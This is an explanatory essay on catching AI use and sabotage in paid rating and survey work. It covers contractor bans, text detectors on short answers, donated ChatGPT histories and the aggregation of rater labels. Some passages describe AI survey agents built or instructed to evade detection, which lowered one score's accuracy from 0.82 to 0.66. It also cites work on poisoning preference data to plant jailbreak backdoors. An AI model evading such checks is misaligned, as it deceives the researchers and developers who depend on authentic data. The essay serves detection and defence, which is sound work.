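For corrections, though, the record shows which words the rater changed, which a text detector can't do. Most of a corrected answer is AI-written by design. Substantial rewriting also leaves many edits to examine. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a dataset in which experts edited human-written and AI-written abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers removed 22 of the 891 sessions as AI-assisted, and the remaining sessions averaged about 270 logged edits each.

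Even a complete log covers only the writing. A rater can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and then explain the choice in their own words. The log would show the pauses and revisions of someone writing their own explanation, but not that the preference label came from the chatbot.

A one-click rating leaves almost no editing record, so the developer can examine only the response time, the pointer movements and perhaps a change to the rating before the rater submits it.

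## How contractors rating ChatGPT's answers were caught using AI

A company without a detailed record of how its raters write has to look for AI use mainly in what they submit. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described how this works on projects that improve OpenAI's models. The article, published by the news outlet 404 Media on 22 September, draws on internal documents and interviews with three unnamed contractors. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand people.

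Contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work, and two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Nobody told Cox how many people were removed, so the case can't show how common AI use was or how many honest people the reviewers removed by mistake.

Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) describes a project in which contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique possible answers. Reviewers can check the summary and the critique for signs of AI writing, but not the ratings.

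### What the reviewers looked for

Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation like too many long dashes, and very fast work. Of these, only speed is evidence of how the work was produced, since reviewers find the other two by reading the work itself.

The written instructions forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other text detector because detectors "are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI either, even to translate or correct their own comments. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

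Judging the clues as a pattern is good advice if they are independent. Suppose 10% of critiques are AI-written and a certain clue is three times as common in those as in the rest. Seeing the clue raises the probability of AI use to 25%, and seeing three independent clues like this raises it to 75%. But the clues may not be independent, since someone who learned formal English at school may use long dashes, stock phrases and tidy paragraphs together.

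Contractors also post examples in their chat channels and ask "Is this AI?". One told Cox that the answer was usually yes. That isn't much evidence of skill, since people post only what already looks suspicious and nobody in the channel knows the truth. The clearest case is a contractor who admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. (Another contractor told Cox of sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, which a search for AI text would not reveal.)

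Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. A spokesperson replied that Mercor's contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it removes people immediately once it confirms AI use. The spokesperson did not explain what counts as confirmation. According to the news site Futurism, Mercor also requires time-tracking software on contractors' computers, so its tools may be quite different from those an individual reviewer could use.

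### Text detectors and short answers

AI detectors are now reliable on long texts. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two flagged none of 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a basic prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages when the model had been given five samples of an author's work and imitated the style. A rater could use the same method by giving a model their old critiques to imitate.

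A critique may be only a sentence or two, though, and length matters a great deal. Many detectors compute a score for each token (a word or part of a word) and take the average. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of the effect. If a threshold lies z standard deviations above the human average for texts of n₀ tokens, the false positive rate at n tokens is

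1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z of 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root halves this to 1.16, and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

They then tested three freely available detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The best was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related models:

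| Length in tokens | Human text flagged, with a threshold set for 200 tokens | AI text caught, with a threshold reset to flag about 5% of human text at each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Resetting the threshold protects honest writers, but the detector then misses most AI text. The formula also relies on the average human score being the same at every length. With a simpler detector, that average was lower for short texts, so the long-text threshold flagged only 1% of 10-token human passages. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about a person based on a short-text detector alone.

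Commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested some on passages under 50 words. In every genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Excluding news, for which the percentages imply only nine passages per model, Pangram missed up to 7% of AI text and GPTZero up to 20%. These are good results, but the AI text came from models from early 2025.

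In their main tests, the cut-off that best separated human from AI text for Pangram also varied, from below 0.01 for short reviews to 1 for novel excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who kept a cut-off suited to long texts would miss more of the short AI-written ones. Pangram (2025) said its tool needs at least 50 words to give a prediction. Subject matter can make short text even harder to classify. In tests on mathematical writing, *SnapJudge* (2026) found Pangram 4 "especially weak on short passages", while detectors built for that kind of text stayed accurate below 100 words.

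A total ban on AI creates a further problem because it covers people who write a comment themselves and have a chatbot polish it. Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict for such text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero seldom labelled them "AI", but the false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones. So a developer who tries to catch polishing will accuse many more honest writers than one who only tries to catch comments written entirely by a chatbot.

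### Asking a chatbot, or comparing with one

Until recently, chatbots were bad at telling reviewers whether a comment was AI-written. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested them on short answers to seven surveys, four of them from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. On average, GPT-4 labelled 42% of the 2021 answers AI-generated and the older GPT-3.5 labelled 6%, presumably all wrongly. GPT-4 labelled a smaller share, 32%, of the answers to a July 2023 survey AI-generated, so these rates could not be used to estimate AI use.

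Their other method compared participants' answers with chatbot answers collected in advance. Four chatbot models together produced 20 sample answers to each survey question, and the method measured how close in meaning each participant's answer was to the most similar sample. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, it flagged one of 643 answers from 2021 and 40 of 1,884 from 2023 and 2024. At a looser threshold of 0.7, it flagged 11% of the 2021 answers and just under 10% of the later ones, so it was no longer detecting AI use.

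The strict version wrongly flags few people, but it probably misses a lot of AI use. It flagged about 2% of the later answers, far below the roughly one-third rate of AI use that other researchers have estimated for some crowd tasks. A developer could adapt it by having several chatbots critique the same pair of answers that the rater saw. This could wrongly flag careful raters, because if answer B gives the wrong year for a battle, they and the chatbots will all point that out.

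Chatbots have since become much better at detecting AI-written text. In Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues' *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. That matches the best detector trained for the task, and Gemini also explains its verdict. The texts averaged 751 words, so the result doesn't establish how well a chatbot would judge a two-sentence critique. But GPT-4's 42% false positive rate can't be used to estimate the rate for current models.

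Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, as distinct from its wording. This matters more to a buyer of ratings, because a rater can reword a chatbot's verdict. Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI ideas in 98% of the texts that people had written from a model's ideas, and the other leading closed models did so in 30% to 80%. But these texts were stories, and a rater's comment such as "A is clearer and B is padded" has hardly any of a story's events or structure to examine.

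### All of a person's answers together

One short answer may contain too little evidence to show whether a rater used AI, but raters submit many. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, built a benchmark called ASURRE to test whether AI use is easier to detect from a full set of answers. They took three real surveys from before 2020 and generated AI versions of the answers in three ways. A model polished the person's own answer, wrote one from the question alone, or answered the whole survey as a particular respondent, based on a description of that person's style, mood and effort.

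They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI submission higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best existing detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93 on answers written from the question alone. On submissions from the role-playing agent, even the best detector for each setting averaged 0.61.

The agent's answers were convincing individually but too regular as a set. In a survey of PhD students, the shortest human answer was typically two words and the shortest AI answer six, and human answers varied about twice as much in length. In a survey on mental health, the agent typically answered ten optional questions, while people answered two. The AI answers also followed the question's wording slightly more closely.

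Wang and colleagues turned these four differences into a score that needs only five respondents known to be human. For each cue, the score is

s × (c − m) / d

where c is the new respondent's value, m is the median of the five, and d is their typical distance from that median. The sign s is +1 if AI answers tend to be higher on this cue and −1 if lower. The respondent's final score is the largest of the four. If the five usually answer two optional questions, give or take one, someone who answers ten scores 8.

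This raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. At a threshold that flags 5% of honest respondents, it caught 28% of AI submissions, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. On the survey with the shortest answers, the existing detectors did better at this threshold. If one respondent in ten used such an agent, about 38% of the flags would be correct. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide whom to review, not to exclude people or refuse to pay them.

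Much of this depends on what people do when questions are optional. Paid raters normally have to fill in every box, which removes one of the four cues. A rater who writes a reason for every choice, all of similar length and on topic, may just be following the instructions. But a rater may write hundreds of critiques, far more than the six to ten answers available here, so a developer could compare the rater's recent work with their earlier work.

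### Human readers

Because detectors were forbidden, OpenAI's projects relied on people to recognise AI-written text, which people generally do poorly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions, like those in online profiles, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Expertise in the subject doesn't help much either. The systematic review in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study of 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. If one text in ten were AI-written, only about 15% of those lecturers' accusations would be right.

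Heavy chatbot users are the main exception to people's difficulty in recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), participants judged whether articles were written by AI and explained their verdicts. Those who often used chatbots for writing were accurate, while those who rarely or never did performed badly and were overconfident.

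Reviewers on these projects may be closer to the first group, because they read ChatGPT's answers as part of their job. They also see many pieces of work by the same contractor. Both are reasons to expect them to do better than the lecturers, but nobody has published a test of such reviewers on short critiques. Inexperienced readers are overconfident, which is a reason not to treat a reviewer's certainty as evidence.

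Academic researchers rely on the same kind of judgement. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at noticing AI use. Researchers worried about the problem were more likely to answer the survey. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

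Of the 44 researchers, 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style and 14 on answers that were very similar across workers. Only five had used a detector. Even so, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Thirteen took no action. A researcher loses very little by leaving a doubtful answer out of a dataset, but a wrongly blocked worker loses income, so blocking a worker needs much better evidence than excluding an answer.

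### Keeping the clues secret

The argument for keeping the cues secret is that people adapt to them. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling their agents to skip some questions and keep answers short, which targets two of the four cues. The score's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.66. A contractor who learns that reviewers look for long dashes can likewise tell the chatbot to leave them out.

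Merely knowing that someone is checking seems to matter less. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which only some writers saw a warning about AI detection. Judges compared the texts in pairs and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. A company can therefore announce that it checks for AI without making evasion much easier, as long as it keeps the details of its checks secret.

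The clues in this case were hardly secret. Researchers had used AI-like style and fast work as signs for years, and anyone can now read about them in Cox's article. Long dashes and speed are also very easy to fake. Keeping clues secret helps most when they are weak evidence, as these are, and least when they take real work to fake, such as a critique that catches small errors in both answers.

This way of catching AI use can harm honest contractors. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer says he was accused of using AI because Pangram had labelled part of an old post 100% AI-written. He could run the same text through Pangram, get the same result, and argue in public that the tool contradicts itself. A contractor accused because a colleague noticed an "overall pattern" has no test to rerun and no specific claim to answer.

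Honest contractors also can't guard against being falsely flagged if they don't know what causes it. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) starts from the premise that academic prose in a second language has recurring features that make it predictable, and predictability is one of the main things detectors measure. A contractor who knew this might keep rough drafts as proof. But on the largest ASURRE survey, the score based on whole sets of answers flagged non-native speakers less often than native ones.

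Secrecy is easier to defend for routine checks than for dismissals. A company could keep its list of clues private but still show an accused contractor the suspect passages and ask them to explain their ratings in conversation. This would reveal something about the clues, but only to people the company was about to remove. It would also help reviewers find out when they were wrong, which they seldom do if accused contractors are removed without a chance to respond.

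A company can also measure its reviewers' mistakes without revealing any clues. It could have some contractors write critiques under supervision, mix these into the ordinary work as gold questions, and count how many the reviewers wrongly label as AI-written.

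## Testing the checks against workers' own ChatGPT histories

Supervised work gives a company some answers it knows to be honest, but people may behave differently when someone is watching. Guntuku and colleagues instead checked ordinary work afterward, by comparing when Prolific workers had done studies with the same workers' ChatGPT histories. This let them see what people had asked the chatbot during a study.

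### Linking the two records

In an unrelated study in winter 2026, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week donated their chat histories. That summer, Guntuku and colleagues asked them to upload their Prolific records too. The invitation did not mention the earlier donation, but the consent form said the researchers might link people's answers to earlier research records. Of these workers, 425 agreed, and 408 of them had usable submissions. Those 408 made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, about 1,750 each.

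Prolific logs when a worker starts and finishes each study. The researchers kept submissions that took at most two hours and fell within the period covered by the worker's chat history. They then looked for ChatGPT messages between the start and the finish, and 12,564 submissions (1.76%) had at least one.

Someone might ask ChatGPT for a recipe during a survey, so an overlap in time does not show that ChatGPT helped with the survey. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge from the messages and the study's title whether ChatGPT had supplied an answer or materially added to one. Polishing a worker's own answer did not count. Other help counted whether or not the study allowed it, and the researchers seldom knew if it did. By this definition, 7,100 submissions (1.00% of the total) were AI-assisted.

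To validate the model, the lead author labelled a random sample of 100 overlapping submissions by hand. The two agreed on 88 of them. Since they would have agreed on about 50 by chance, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model's mistakes can't have inflated the 1% figure much, because it judged only submissions that overlapped with a message. Even if all of those had involved assistance, the share would have been 1.76%.

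### Many workers, few submissions

About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. The 68% figure is less certain than the overall 1% because workers with any overlapping submissions had about 39 of them on average, and a single wrong label was enough to misclassify an honest worker as an AI user.

Far fewer people report using AI. Guntuku and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those they asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the statement about AI gives an estimate for the group without revealing anyone's answer. That estimate was 14%, which was not significantly higher than 11%.

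About 63% of Prolific workers in a follow-up survey used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers would have used it on a study. Either the donors were unusual or many survey respondents didn't report using it on a study. Since anonymity made little difference to their answers, some may have forgotten asking ChatGPT one question across hundreds of studies.

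The 1% is far below the earlier estimates of 9% for three Prolific studies and 33% to 46% for summaries written on Mechanical Turk. Guntuku and colleagues consider the figures compatible, because AI use can be common on tasks where it is tempting and rare across everything a worker does. They found no increase in AI use over the three years. Workers tended to ask ChatGPT about particular questions rather than give it whole studies. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the submission.

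The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. Without these workers, the share of submissions that were assisted would have been 0.40% instead of 1.00%.

But even these 21 people mostly worked without ChatGPT. The researchers' figures imply that they made about 82,000 submissions and used it on roughly one in 18. Discarding all their work would remove about 17 unassisted submissions for every assisted one.

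### What researchers and the platform missed

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 61 assisted submissions, the workers' messages to ChatGPT included an instruction not to use AI. One of these workers withdrew the submission, and the other 60 got paid.

Some requesters may have noticed AI use and approved the work anyway. Xu and Malkin, for instance, paid everyone in their survey, including the people they suspected. Still, the approval rates show that workers risked little by using AI, and that a platform can learn almost nothing about AI use from rejections.

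That is a problem for Prolific because it uses rejections to judge its workers. Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, says that rejections lower a participant's quality score and people with low scores lose access to studies. The 21 heaviest users had about 217 assisted submissions each. At the overall rejection rate, each could expect fewer than one of those submissions to be rejected.

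Prolific also offers researchers a check for AI-assisted answers, but only for free-text questions. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, it looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, and does not analyse the words. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Some of these also involved help with free text, so at most 42.5% of the assisted submissions had nothing for the check to examine. The check would not cover preference labels either, because they are not free text.

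The approval figures are not a fair test of the check, because Prolific introduced it in May 2025, more than two years into the period studied, and the researchers did not know which studies used it. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in Prolific's own tests, 98.7% of flags were correct and the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. But if 1% of answers were AI-assisted, only about 63% of flags would be correct, even if the check caught every AI-assisted answer.

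Looking for fast work would not have helped much either, because longer submissions were more likely to be assisted. Long studies contain more questions, and so more occasions to ask for help, so this pattern doesn't mean that ChatGPT slowed people down. The analysis did not compare people doing the same study, and a developer would need that comparison before treating either fast or slow work as suspicious.

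### Judging workers over many tasks

Guntuku and colleagues recommend adding checks that combine evidence about a worker from many studies. They cite earlier research in which a vetted list of Mechanical Turk workers improved data quality. Such checks make sense because AI use is concentrated among a few people, whose records should look different over time even if no single answer reveals that they used AI.

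If a worker uses AI on a share a of n submissions, and a check catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the expected number of flags is

n × (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose the check catches half of the assisted submissions and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others. The heaviest users had assistance on about 5.5% of their submissions, and everyone else averaged 0.4%. Over 20 submissions, a heavy user can expect 0.7 flags and an ordinary worker 0.2, so about half of the heavy users would have none. Over 1,000 submissions, a heavy user can expect 33 flags and an ordinary worker 8, and a limit of 20 flags would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

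A platform can do this, and so can a developer whose raters complete hundreds of tasks, but a researcher who sees each worker only once can't. An honest habit can still trigger the same flag repeatedly, so someone should look at the answers and hear the worker's explanation before removing anyone. The arithmetic also doesn't help with choices and ratings until there is a check that works on them.

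### What the histories leave out

The 408 workers were experienced volunteers who used ChatGPT every week and had agreed twice to share their records. Those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is somewhat reassuring. But only 767 of the 2,884 eligible workers completed the original study and donated their histories. People who knew their histories contained answers to paid studies had a reason not to donate, and the comparison between those who declined and those who agreed to the second request doesn't include anyone who dropped out earlier.

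Selecting regular ChatGPT users probably raises the estimate above the rate for Prolific as a whole, while leaving out other chatbots lowers it. About three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. Conversations that workers had deleted would also be missing. If the missing services and conversations doubled the total, it would still be only 2%. Mechanical Turk has had much worse problems, so the result shouldn't be applied there.

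The histories also don't show what the worker submitted, and someone may have read ChatGPT's suggested answer and ignored it. A keystroke log shows what the worker typed but not what ChatGPT suggested, so researchers would learn more by collecting both for the same submissions.

### The dispute over automated respondents

Donated chat histories come from people, so they can't show how many survey accounts belong to AI agents working without a person. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that current detection methods failed to identify. His 2025 paper showed that automated respondents could pass standard checks, but it did not show how common they were.

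Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The study, which Prolific funded, flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were mostly poor, like those of the simple scripted bots that have existed for decades. When the researchers ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

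In testing, Prolific's detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people would still have a 29% chance of making no mistakes among 124, so the few flags outside Mechanical Turk could all be false.

How often the detector misses agents is less certain. The test used four commercial agents and one that Prolific's engineers had designed to avoid detection. A detector that catches these may not catch an agent built by somebody else. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the study's claims because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. He also pointed to the company's financial interest in the result.

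Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, invites Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. That test would be useful, but it would cover only one more agent. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, also object that Westwood has not released his code. They argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

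Publishing either tool could help people cheat, so both sides have a reason to keep theirs secret, but an independent tester could use both without releasing them. CloudResearch, another survey platform, has announced a similar effort, a $50,000 competition run by MIT to build an agent that avoids detection.

Gordon's account of Prolific's internal test also compares several checks that other researchers can use. The last column below applies the results to a sample in which 1% of respondents are agents:

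| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| Automated risk score (reCAPTCHA) | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Questions about visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Consistency between paired questions | 30% | 15% | 2% |

Mouse tracking did far better than attention checks, but most of its flags would still be wrong at this rate. Gordon also warns that researchers probably need to set new limits for mouse movements in each survey.

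A much higher rival estimate comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), which reports that 6% to 41% of online participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* puts the figure for Prolific at 6%. If people online fail as often as people tested in person, nearly 4% of Prolific respondents were agents.

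But people at home are probably less attentive, and someone who asks a chatbot about one test question can fail without being an agent. The same article describes research by CloudResearch's cofounder, Leib Litman, on Mechanical Turk accounts that looked like bots. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name. Litman's team then interviewed some of them on video and found that they were people, many of whom spoke little English. So the higher estimate may include many careless or confused humans, though this doesn't show that Prolific's lower estimate is right.

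*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from researchers who had suggested, partly from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. They now accept a critic's argument that these patterns were not enough to establish the presence of bots, but they still consider such online studies vulnerable.

Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch has since detected fully autonomous agents in less than 0.1% of its traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a few were sophisticated and expensive.

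Gordon thinks low pay and the risk of a ban will keep the numbers down. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that this argument is weakening. They had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three used freely available models and software on the researchers' own computer, so the only running cost was electricity. These three were competitive with the commercial agents, which makes the present low numbers a poor guide to future ones.

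No single check in Rilla and colleagues' experiment reliably caught every agent. Written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing and clicks did. The cheapest agents had the most humanlike timing but wrote the least humanlike answers. Rilla and colleagues recommend stronger identity checks and combining behavioural records with text analysis. Identity checks make it harder to run many fake accounts, but a verified worker could still let an agent do the work.

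## Raters who choose the wrong answer on purpose

A contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox they had sabotaged the work, sometimes by choosing an answer at random and sometimes by picking the worst one. It felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", though the contractor doubted it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

One anonymous account can't show how common sabotage is, but the doubt is reasonable. Suppose 300 raters each supply the same number of preference labels, and one always picks the worse answer. Each false label cancels a true one, so the better answers' lead shrinks by 2 parts in 300, or about 0.7%. If that rater clicked at random instead, the lead would shrink by half as much. Reward models can tolerate far more scattered error than that. In an experiment on the HH-RLHF dataset in *Aligning to Illusions*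 (2026), the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved only when 16% of the labels were randomly swapped for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one.

A few raters can do more harm if they judge honestly on most items and lie only on chosen topics. They may not want a worse model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters may misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own beliefs. It cites earlier work showing that standard training combines preferences much like a points-based voting rule, which gives raters a reason to lie. For example, a rater who likes answer A best, B second and C least may claim to prefer C to B, because B is A's main rival.

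A deceptive rater may answer at random, invert every judgment or lie selectively. Some of these behaviors are much easier to detect than others.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The classic way to find unreliable raters without gold questions comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each person compiling patient records made mistakes when nobody knew the true answers. Toloka's documentation for a software version, *DawidSkene*, describes a program that estimates the right answer to each task from the raters' answers and error rates, then uses those estimated answers to re-estimate each rater's error rates. The program can start from a majority vote and repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

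Agreement between raters reveals their accuracy because careful people tend to agree with one another. Let e be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, so that e is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two raters choose between two options, make independent errors and are equally accurate whichever option is right, then

2 × (share of tasks on which they agree) − 1 = e₁ × e₂

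If two careful raters are each right 90% of the time, and a saboteur who inverts every judgment is therefore right 10% of the time, the careful raters agree with each other on 82% of tasks and each agrees with the saboteur on 18%. These three agreement rates determine the size of e for each person.

A developer can't tell from agreement rates alone which raters are honest, because two saboteurs and one careful rater would produce the same rates as two careful raters and one saboteur. The developer has to assume that most raters are honest, or know at least one who is.

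The program then adds up the votes, giving each a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy:

| Rater | Accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2.2 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 0 |
| Inverts every judgment | 10% | −2.2 |
| Careful, but inverts 2% of judgments | 88.4% | 2.0 |

A constant inverter has a negative weight, so their vote for B counts as a vote for A. If one careful rater picks A while two random raters and an inverter pick B, the weights favour A by 4.4, which makes A about 99% likely to be right. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) extended this idea to tasks with more than two options by estimating a worker's skill separately from their intention.

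Simulations suggest that such methods tolerate a lot of crude sabotage. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added random raters until they supplied half of all labels and found Dawid and Skene's method consistently robust. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though the results became more erratic. A weighted majority vote did worse than a plain one once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool.

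A check like this would probably catch the contractor who spoke to Cox. Someone who guesses half the time and inverts the other half is right on about 30% of tasks, far below any honest rater. But the method needs several people to judge the same items, and preference data often have only one label per item. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) notes that in HH-RLHF, a single person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the Anthropic researchers who collected those data did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a small number whose work was very poor.

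A developer in that position could compare each rater with a reward model trained on everyone else's labels. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, trained on clean data, matched 73% of the human labels in a test set. At that rate, a rater who always reversed their real preference would match the model only 27% of the time, and the developer could detect this from a few dozen labels.

### Lies on two items in a hundred

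Selective lying is much harder to find. Dawid and Skene's model assumes a rater behaves the same way on every item, but a selective liar answers nearly every item carefully and lies on the rest. In the table above, lying on 2% of items lowers the rater's accuracy by less than two percentage points and barely changes the weight of their vote, including on the items they lie about.

Gold questions often miss the lies. If a rater lies on 2% of items and the developer places 50 gold questions at random, there is a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance that none of them falls on a lie. The developer would need 149 gold questions for a 95% chance that at least one does. Even then, the rater's wrong answer proves little, because an honest rater with 90% accuracy gets about five of 50 wrong, while an otherwise equally accurate liar averages 5.8.

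With preference labels, honest disagreement hides the remaining deliberate errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets and adds that individual items have no true label to check a rater against. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people even contradict themselves. The reward model matches 73% of honest labels, and it would match 72.1% of the labels from a rater who lies on 2% of items. Telling those rates apart reliably would take more than 9,000 labels from that rater, and honest raters surely differ from one another by more than one percentage point.

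Checking each topic separately would help. Suppose a rater has labelled 1,000 items and lies on all 20 that concern one topic. The rater would agree with the reward model on about five of those 20, clearly fewer than the 15 or so expected from an honest rater. A developer who suspected the topic in advance could also put ten gold questions on it instead of spreading them across all topics.

There are two problems with this. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority on that subject would match just as rarely as the liar, and such people are common on political or moral questions. Raters may also learn to recognise gold questions. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that fraudsters who run many accounts can identify these questions and answer them honestly.

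### Raters who act together

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If two raters agree beforehand on every answer, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the pair's shared answer is right 75% of the time, and a third, honest rater is also right 75% of the time. The pair agree with each other on every task and with the honest rater on 62.5% of tasks. The formula above then gives an accuracy of 100% for each colluder and 62.5% for the honest rater. The program would therefore accept the colluders' answers even when they lied.

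Adding honest raters to the same items would correct this, so the danger depends on how many colluders judge each item. Random assignment of tasks makes it unlikely that two colluders will judge the same one. If ten of 300 raters collude and three people judge each item, about 0.3% of items will have two or more colluders.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method for finding raters who collude. When honest raters err independently, their agreement rates with everyone else follow a regular pattern, of which the formula above is the simplest case. Colluders' agreement rates with one another may not fit this pattern. The method splits raters into two groups by how well they fit the pattern, but it can't identify the honest group without a trusted rater or assuming that most raters are honest. It also requires more than four honest raters for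 a choice between two options, and more than 25 for a five-point scale.

Traganitis and Giannakis sensibly merge the suspects' labels into one combined vote per item and count it alongside the honest votes. This removes most of the benefit of colluding. A developer who wrongly suspects a group loses some labels but has not dismissed anyone.

### What a record of the work adds

Response times would reveal the contractor's random clicking, which involved no reading, but not the deliberate choices of the worst answer, which can take as long as honest ones. Keystrokes and edits have the same weakness, because a person can write a false critique as carefully as a true one.

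Some uses of response time would even help a rater who chooses the wrong answer on purpose. Methods that treat fast choices as strong preferences give the most influence to labels on pairs where one answer is obviously better, which is where an inverted label is most wrong.

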